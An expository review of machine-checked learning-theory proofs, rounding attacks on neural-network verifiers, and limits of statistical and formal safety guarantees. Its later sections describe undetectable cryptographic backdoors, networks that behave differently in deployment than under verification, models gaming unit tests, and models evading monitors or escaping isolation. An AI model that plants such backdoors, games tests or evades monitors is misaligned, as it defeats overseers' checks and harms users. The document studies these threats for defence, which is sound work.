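Computers have checked proofs of several general theorems about learning, but hardly any proofs of bounds specific to deep networks. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact real numbers, while the program uses rounded ones, and rounding can make a certificate false.

### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians usually rely on readers to find mistakes in proofs, and readers can miss them. The most accurate version of LipSDP, for example, used inequalities that turned out to be false.

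A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The user writes the definitions and the theorem, then supplies a proof, often with help from automated search. A small part of the program, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and the rules of logic. For example, to prove that relu(x) + relu(−x) is never negative, the user would define relu(z) as max(z, 0), prove that relu(z) is never negative, and apply a library theorem that the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative.

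A correct kernel rejects invalid proofs even if the search tools have bugs. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the search tools, and check that the definitions and the theorem mean what they should.

### A generalisation theorem in Lean

Sonoda and colleagues spent more than two years on their Lean proof of the generalisation bound based on Rademacher complexity R, which measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. The proof concerns the largest gap, in either direction, between a function's average on the n examples and its expected value. For a neural network, each function in the class is the loss at one setting of the weights. The table shows the main results for functions with values between −1 and 1.

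| Name in Lean | What it proves |
|---|---|
| `abs_symmetrization_equation` | Random signs can replace the comparison between two independent samples |
| `expectation_le_rademacher` | The largest gap is at most 2R on average (stated for sums, so both sides are n times larger) |
| `uniformDeviation_bounded_difference` | Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 2/n |
| `uniform_deviation_tail_bound_countable_of_pos` | The largest gap reaches 2R + ε with probability at most exp(−nε²/2) |

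The fourth result follows from the third by McDiarmid's inequality, which they also had to prove. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.01. R here is an average over all possible training sets, so nobody can calculate it from one sample. But their bound for linear models holds for every sample, so it holds for the average too.

"Countable" in the last name refers to a condition that textbooks often leave implicit. A class is countable if its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The largest gap over a countable class always has well-defined probabilities, but it may not over an uncountable class, such as the class of real-valued weights.

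Sonoda and colleagues solve this by using a countable set of weights that comes arbitrarily close to all the others, such as weights that are fractions. The largest gap over the fractions equals the largest gap over all real weights if the loss on each example and the expected loss both change continuously with the weights. Proving that the expected loss is continuous requires a property called first countability, which the space of ordinary weight vectors has. As far as they know, standard textbooks do not emphasise this property.

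The theorem for real weights has a continuity condition, so it can cover the ramp loss used in margin bounds but not the error rate, which changes in jumps. If the weights are 32-bit numbers, the class is finite, and the countable version of the theorem also covers the error rate.

They spent another half a year on Dudley's entropy integral, which bounds Rademacher complexity by counting how many functions are needed to approximate the class at finer and finer scales. The Dudley bound and the main theorem cannot be combined as stated, because the theorem uses a version of R with an absolute value inside the maximum and the Dudley bound uses one without it. Their comparison lemma shows that the version without the absolute value is at most the version with it, but combining the results requires the reverse inequality. Adding the negative of every function to the class makes the two versions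 equal, so this gap should be easy to close.

### A finite set of weights

In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) avoided these difficulties by allowing only finitely many weight settings. They used another proof assistant, Coq (now called Rocq), to check the argument that combines Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound, and applied the result to small networks.

A finite set covers every network that a computer can store, though Sonoda and colleagues consider it insufficient for modern analyses. The resulting bound is usually vacuous for large networks. The description-length bounds that gave useful numbers for real networks rely on a weighted version of the finite-set argument, so they are closer to Bagnall and Stewart's proof than to the newer one.

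### A library written with AI agents

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) present a Lean library of about 30,000 lines, with more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas. They describe it as built from scratch, but Sonoda and colleagues report that it started from existing code, including their own. The library's main bounds measure complexity only among functions close to the best one, rather than over the whole class. For linear regression, they give a bound on the squared error that shrinks like 1/n.

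Humans planned the proofs, and the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, wrote them in Lean over about 500 hours of supervised work. The agent proved about 15 per cent of the results alone. It completed about 30 per cent from a sketch and 40 per cent from a full proof in ordinary language, and the remaining 15 per cent needed human intervention. The agent failed about 70 per cent of the time when its instructions were loose, but about 15 per cent of first attempts failed when it had a precise target, a list of relevant lemmas and a detailed plan.

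Retrying a failed instruction unchanged almost never worked. One inequality took four versions of the plan. The first applied Fatou's lemma to t log t, which is negative between 0 and 1, but Lean's library has the lemma only for nonnegative functions. The agent succeeded once the humans explained how to shift the function to make it nonnegative.

### When the statement is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also found that three target statements were false. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing larger rewrites until humans produced counterexamples. One statement assumed a limit on how many more balls it takes to cover a set when their radius halves, but no such limit exists in general. If m points are all 1.5 apart, one ball of radius 2 centred on any of them covers them all, but balls of radius 1 cover only one point each, so it takes m of them.

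The Lean version of the linear regression theorem printed in the paper is also true but too weak. The theorem bounds the squared error by C₁ times a quantity proportional to 1/n, with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r), where r is the rank of the data matrix. The Lean version requires only that suitable positive constants C₁ and C₂ exist once the data and the estimator are fixed. One can then make C₁ so large that the error stays within the bound at least half the time, and C₂ so small that the required probability is no more than one half. The same conclusion would hold for any estimator, however bad. The proof may well give constants that work in every case, but the kernel checked only the printed statement. The paper's more general error bound has explicit constants, so it does not have this problem.

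Formalisation also exposed conditions that textbooks usually omit. Lean gives every expression a value, and it sets the average of a function to 0 if the true average does not exist. A bound containing such an average could compare the error with a meaningless 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to assume explicitly that the averages exist and that certain sets are not empty.

### Which theorems are still unchecked

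Both Lean libraries apply their general theorems only to linear models. Sonoda and colleagues leave for future work the step that turns a bound on a model's outputs into a bound on a Lipschitz loss, so their library does not yet contain even a margin bound for linear classifiers. Bartlett and colleagues' margin bound for deep networks also needs that step, plus a way to count approximations layer by layer. Its proof also uses Dudley's integral.

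Sonoda and colleagues' survey of related work lists formal proofs about reinforcement learning, classifiers with a single threshold and the expressive power of deep networks. It lists none for PAC-Bayes bounds, the stability of stochastic gradient descent or the convergence of wide networks to low training loss. The survey is not exhaustive, so such proofs may exist.

### How rounding breaks a certificate

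A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits. After 16,777,216, the next number the format can represent is 16,777,218. The exact sum of 16,777,216 and 1 is halfway between the two, and the standard rule rounds it back to 16,777,216.

Suppose a unit in a network adds its input x, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, in that order. In exact arithmetic the sum is x. At x = 1, however, the program returns 0, because rounding in the first addition loses the 1. A program that adds the two large numbers first returns 1. A certificate that the output at x = 1 exceeds 0.5 is correct in exact arithmetic but false for the first program.

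Rounding errors in ordinary networks are much smaller, but they can change a prediction when two classes have nearly equal scores. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such inputs and found some that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

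In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed the network itself to exploit rounding. They showed how to add a backdoor to any network so that the verifier misses it completely. Changing the weights very slightly defeats this attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász et al., 2025) shows that the deployed program's answer may lie outside a verifier's interval even if the verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, which ensures that the interval contains the exact answer. In the example, a verifier that cancels the large numbers first gets the interval [1, 1], but the program that adds them in the other order outputs 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment, and every verifier they tested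 was vulnerable.

A certificate can instead allow for the largest rounding error that any order of addition could produce. For a sum of m numbers, this error is at most about (m − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. In the example, this limit is about 4, so a verifier using it could not certify that the output exceeds 0.5. For 1,000 numbers with absolute values up to 1, the limit is about 0.06. Later layers can multiply the error by up to their Lipschitz constant K, so the allowance may become too large to be useful in a deep network.

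### One definition for running and verifying

Rounding is one of several ways the verified network can differ from the one that runs. People usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch, export it to an exchange format and give the exported copy to a verifier. The conversion may miss a branch in the program or pad images differently, in which case the certificate describes a slightly different network.

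George and colleagues designed TorchLean to avoid this by using one definition of a network for running it, computing gradients and checking certificates. The definition is a graph of basic operations, each with a precise meaning in Lean, and it can run on exact numbers, rounded numbers or intervals. An outside solver can search for a certificate, but TorchLean accepts it only after recalculating the necessary bounds on that graph.

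TorchLean proves that backpropagation on a computation graph computes the correct derivative if each operation's derivative rule is correct. For relu, this excludes inputs of exactly 0, where the derivative does not exist. TorchLean also proves that interval propagation gives valid bounds for a supported set of operations, and that translating a restricted class of programs into graphs preserves their meaning. The translation proof does not yet cover every program a user can write in TorchLean.

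TorchLean includes a model of rounded 32-bit arithmetic that specifies every bit of each result. A second model computes each operation exactly and then rounds, which makes it easier to add up errors through a network. George and colleagues prove that the two models agree for basic arithmetic as long as no result overflows or becomes undefined.

### What TorchLean has verified

The examples are small. One is a linear classifier for 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, with 650 weights including biases. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and TorchLean certified 318 of them as robust to changes of up to 0.02 per input value. The worst case for a linear classifier is easy to calculate exactly, so this example tests the checking procedure more than the strength of the bounds.

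TorchLean also reports results on 30 robustness questions about fully connected networks for MNIST. Interval propagation in Lean proved none of them, and the tighter linear bounds proved six. An outside solver found bounds for 13, but these count as TorchLean results only once Lean has checked them.

Even the six are weaker than a proof checked by the kernel, because the Lean program calculated the bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel cannot check. Rounding could have made a bound slightly too tight.

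Using the bit-level model instead is very slow. In an experiment on neural controllers, one stage of the search took about 1,212 seconds with this model, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in PyTorch.

### What must still be trusted

Large networks need graphics processors, and TorchLean can use them through code written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Lean does not verify this code. The software may add numbers in an order that varies between runs, or combine a multiplication and an addition so that it rounds once instead of twice.

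TorchLean includes a theorem that a mathematical definition of FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, gives the same result as the definition of ordinary attention. The simplified version that George and colleagues print defines FlashAttention as ordinary attention, so the two are equal by definition. They test the CUDA code against ordinary attention but do not prove that it matches.

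The floating-point standard specifies exactly how to round basic arithmetic, but it leaves functions such as exp and tanh largely to software libraries, so two machines that follow the standard can give different results for them. TorchLean fixes a method for some of these functions and can get guaranteed ranges for others from an outside library, which users then have to trust.

George and colleagues write such requirements into their theorems as named assumptions. One is that the machine's 32-bit arithmetic matches the bit-level model, which they have not proved for any particular hardware. To reduce what users must trust, they suggest stricter tests of the CUDA code and, eventually, verified versions of its most important operations.

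## Which failures do the guarantees leave possible?

Even if every theorem is correct, its assumptions hold and rounding errors cause no trouble, a network can still fail on rare inputs, under new conditions, or on inputs designed to trigger hidden behaviour. It can also do harm that falls outside the theorems' definitions of failure.

### Failures too rare for a test to find

If a network's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes a million independent tests is (1 − p)^1,000,000, or about exp(−1,000,000p). This chance is 5 per cent when p is (ln 20)/1,000,000, or about 3 in a million. A million tests without a failure therefore give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The tests cannot establish that the true number is zero, though it could be.

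Most of the earlier bounds allow far more failures. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.12 percentage points for the same million tests, which allows 1.2 million failures in a billion uses. Training-set bounds are weaker still. For a network with a b-bit description and no mistakes on its n training examples, the same reasoning plus a union bound limits the failure rate to (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. Zhu and colleagues used 504,885 training prompts, and their shortest description had 3,426 bits. Even if a model with that description had answered every prompt correctly, this formula would allow 4.7 million failures in a billion uses.

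Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. If none of a million tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in a million, and if one fails, it is about 4.7 in a million. If a developer then retrains the network to fix the failure, the retrained network needs new tests.

An average failure rate also describes random inputs, but attackers choose theirs. At a rate of 3 in a million, an attacker guessing at random would find an input that fails after about 330,000 attempts on average. If the network is deterministic, the attacker can reuse that input as often as they like, on every copy.

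Certificates that cover a whole region of inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu, rule out even rare failures inside that region. But someone has to define the region mathematically, which is much harder for "all requests for medical advice" than for the five numbers about aircraft that ACAS Xu takes as input.

### When conditions change

Suppose a network has an error rate of 1 per cent on the distribution that supplied its training and test data. In use, four-fifths of its inputs come from that distribution and the rest are of a kind that never occurs in it. The network's overall error rate could then be anywhere between 0.8 and 20.8 per cent, and more data from the original distribution would not narrow that range.

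A guarantee for the new conditions needs some assumption that links them to the old ones. For example, one could assume that the right answers stay the same and that no set of inputs becomes more than M times as likely as before. The inputs that the network gets wrong form one such set, so the network's error rate can rise at most M-fold. With M = 5, an error rate of 1 per cent becomes at most 5 per cent. If inputs that used to have probability zero now have a positive probability, no finite M satisfies this assumption.

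*A Practical Theory of Generalization in Selectivity Learning* (2024) proves a result of this kind for models that estimate what share of a database a query will match. Under three assumptions, a model with error at most ε on the training distribution has error at most C√ε on the new distribution, for some constant C. With C = 1, an error of 0.01 could become 0.1. The paper also warns that nobody can expect a model to do well on an arbitrary new distribution.

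Zhu and colleagues avoid such assumptions by requiring n′ labelled prompts from the new distribution. For a model chosen without looking at those prompts, with g answers to each, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy on the new distribution ≥ measured accuracy there − (1 + 1/√g) √(ln(2/δ) / 2n′).

The formula no longer includes the description length because it covers only one model. With 4,096 prompts, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 2.4 percentage points. This is in effect an ordinary held-out test with an allowance for the randomness of the answers. The guarantee does not use the training data, so nobody can issue it before collecting and checking examples from the new conditions.

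Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four fine-tuned models on the other three tasks. All 12 guarantees were non-vacuous, and nine exceeded the base model's accuracy. The model trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The model trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy on mathematics 4 points below the base model's, though part of that shortfall comes from the bound's penalty. No model trained on another task had a guaranteed accuracy above 13 per cent on database queries. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the original four bounds, because each covered only the task its model was trained on.

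A certificate about the function a network computes still holds when the input distribution changes. But a classifier that provably gives the same answer throughout a region may be wrong everywhere in it, and a network is more likely to be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

### Triggers that no test will find

A network with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger. If the trigger is a particular sequence of 20 letters, a random sequence of that length matches it with probability about 5 × 10⁻²⁹. For inputs made of random letters, the backdoor therefore adds almost nothing to the population error, and random tests will practically never set it off. Even a bound of one in a trillion on that error is compatible with a backdoor that works every time someone enters the trigger.

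In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that finding the trigger can be infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. A malicious trainer adds a signature check to the network. If the input contains a valid signature, hidden in tiny changes to its numbers, the network gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it answers as before. An investigator who can only send inputs to the network would have to forge a signature to see any difference.

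An investigator who can read the weights might notice the signature check. For some simpler models, whose first layer consists of random features, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor even from someone with the weights. The trainer follows the normal training procedure but draws the random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no practical computer can solve.

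This also limits certification. Suppose the backdoor lets the trainer change the network's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. A sound verifier then cannot certify that the network is robust to changes of that size, because it isn't. If a fast, sound verifier regularly certified honest networks of the same type, its results would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Such a verifier must therefore return "unknown" for nearly all the honest networks too.

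The result concerns a trainer who deliberately plants a backdoor, and it does not show that ordinary training produces one. A deceptive model with low loss raises a similar problem without a malicious trainer. For an organisation that buys a network, controlling how the random numbers are drawn may be more useful than inspecting the finished weights.

### Small changes and low error can still be harmful

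A network that gives the same dangerous instructions in reply to every question has a Lipschitz constant K of 0, the best possible value. A small K can even be a fault, because questions that differ by only one character, such as "Is 5 mg safe?" and "Is 50 mg safe?", may need opposite answers.

Whether an answer counts as an error depends on who or what marks it. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for programming limits how often the model's code fails the unit tests that come with each task. If a model learns to recognise the tests and return the expected outputs without solving the problem, its code still counts as correct under the theorem. A high guaranteed accuracy would then mean that the trick also works on new tasks.

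An error rate also counts a misspelt name and a fatal dose equally. One can bound the average severity of mistakes instead, but the penalty in a bound of this type is proportional to the range of possible severity scores. The rarest and most serious harms are the hardest to bound in this way. For example, if an ordinary mistake scores 1 and the worst mistake scores 1,000, the penalty of 2.4 percentage points becomes 24 per answer, equivalent to 24 ordinary mistakes in every answer, and the bound would be useless for most purposes.

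### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes stating the desired behaviour explicitly and proving that a system meets it. This approach needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that, within the world model, the system satisfies the specification or the probability of a violation stays below some limit.

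Such a proof is appealing partly because other people can check it without trusting the system or its developer. It could also cover situations that no tester thought of, provided the world model includes them. Tegmark argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative safety bound should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without one. In a small example he describes, a program extracts the algorithm that a neural network has learned for adding numbers, rewrites it in Python and proves that it is correct for all numbers. This proof covers behaviour outside the training set, but it relies on an exact definition of addition, and there is no such definition of harm.

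### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harm happens in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander to prove that certain bugs would not make the program fail, but the proof did not cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. According to the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Eliminating every software failure would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

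Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require a detailed description of its initial state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

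A proof about a machine also has to describe the machine in use. A buyer cannot easily confirm that a DNA synthesiser has exactly the circuits in its proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which model is replying. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

A critical comment published with the essay replies that the essay attacks a much broader claim than the one proponents make. It argues that one can prove that a synthesiser will not make certain listed pathogens, or that a computer rejects anyone without the right password, without simulating a human body. This is a good reply for properties with exact definitions. But a synthesiser that refuses every listed sequence could still make a new pathogen that is not on the list, so a narrower specification is easier to prove but excludes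 less harm.

Dickson also treats the proposal as demanding a zero failure rate, although one passage he discusses requires only that the risk stay below a conservative limit. A limit on risk is a more reasonable goal, but it still depends on the world model. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model omits something important. The overall limit is just over 1 per cent, and improving the proof cannot bring it below 1 per cent.

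The lack of such proofs today would matter less if AI systems could do most of the mathematics. Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help prove theorems but sees little sign that it will soon solve the modelling and specification problems. The Lean library that Zhang, Lee and Liu built with a coding agent gives some support to this view, because people were needed to show that three of the target statements were false. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) is milder in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants researchers to pursue it alongside other methods, but thinks many papers claim far too much for it.

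Dickson's argument is convincing against proofs that a system will never harm anyone, but weaker against proofs about passwords, access controls and other components designed to follow exact rules.

### What developers' safety cases rely on

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their use to safety-critical industries. A bound could be part of the evidence in a safety case.

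OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The safeguards listed in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* include checking the training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests, isolating models during training, and monitoring their actions. They do not include a bound on the weights, the output or the population error. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

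By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It described several layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. These tests can find weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain. The safety case for the Scientist AI does use a bound, but the Scientist AI is a proposed design.

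Simple statistical bounds could still help with individual safeguards. If a monitor catches all 1,000 harmful actions that testers planted, then with 95 per cent confidence it misses at most about 0.3 per cent of harmful actions drawn from the same distribution. But a model's own harmful actions may differ from the planted ones, especially if it acts to evade the monitor.

The benefit of combining safeguards again depends on whether their failures are independent. If three safeguards each miss 0.3 per cent of harmful actions and their failures are independent, all three miss about 27 in a billion. If they all miss the same actions, the combined rate is still 0.3 per cent. Without evidence about how their failures are related, the combined miss rate is guaranteed only to be no higher than that of the best single safeguard.

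OpenAI has also proposed limits on how capable models may become before their developers must prove that they have adequate safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants to base these limits on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token, so a loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4. A lower value means better predictions.

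The generalisation bounds for language models would be little use for enforcing such a limit because they show only that the loss on new text is at most some value, and so that the model is at least somewhat capable. To stay under a capability limit, a developer has to show that the loss is not too low. An ordinary test on fresh text can do this, but the perplexity it measures misses some of what a model can do. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step.
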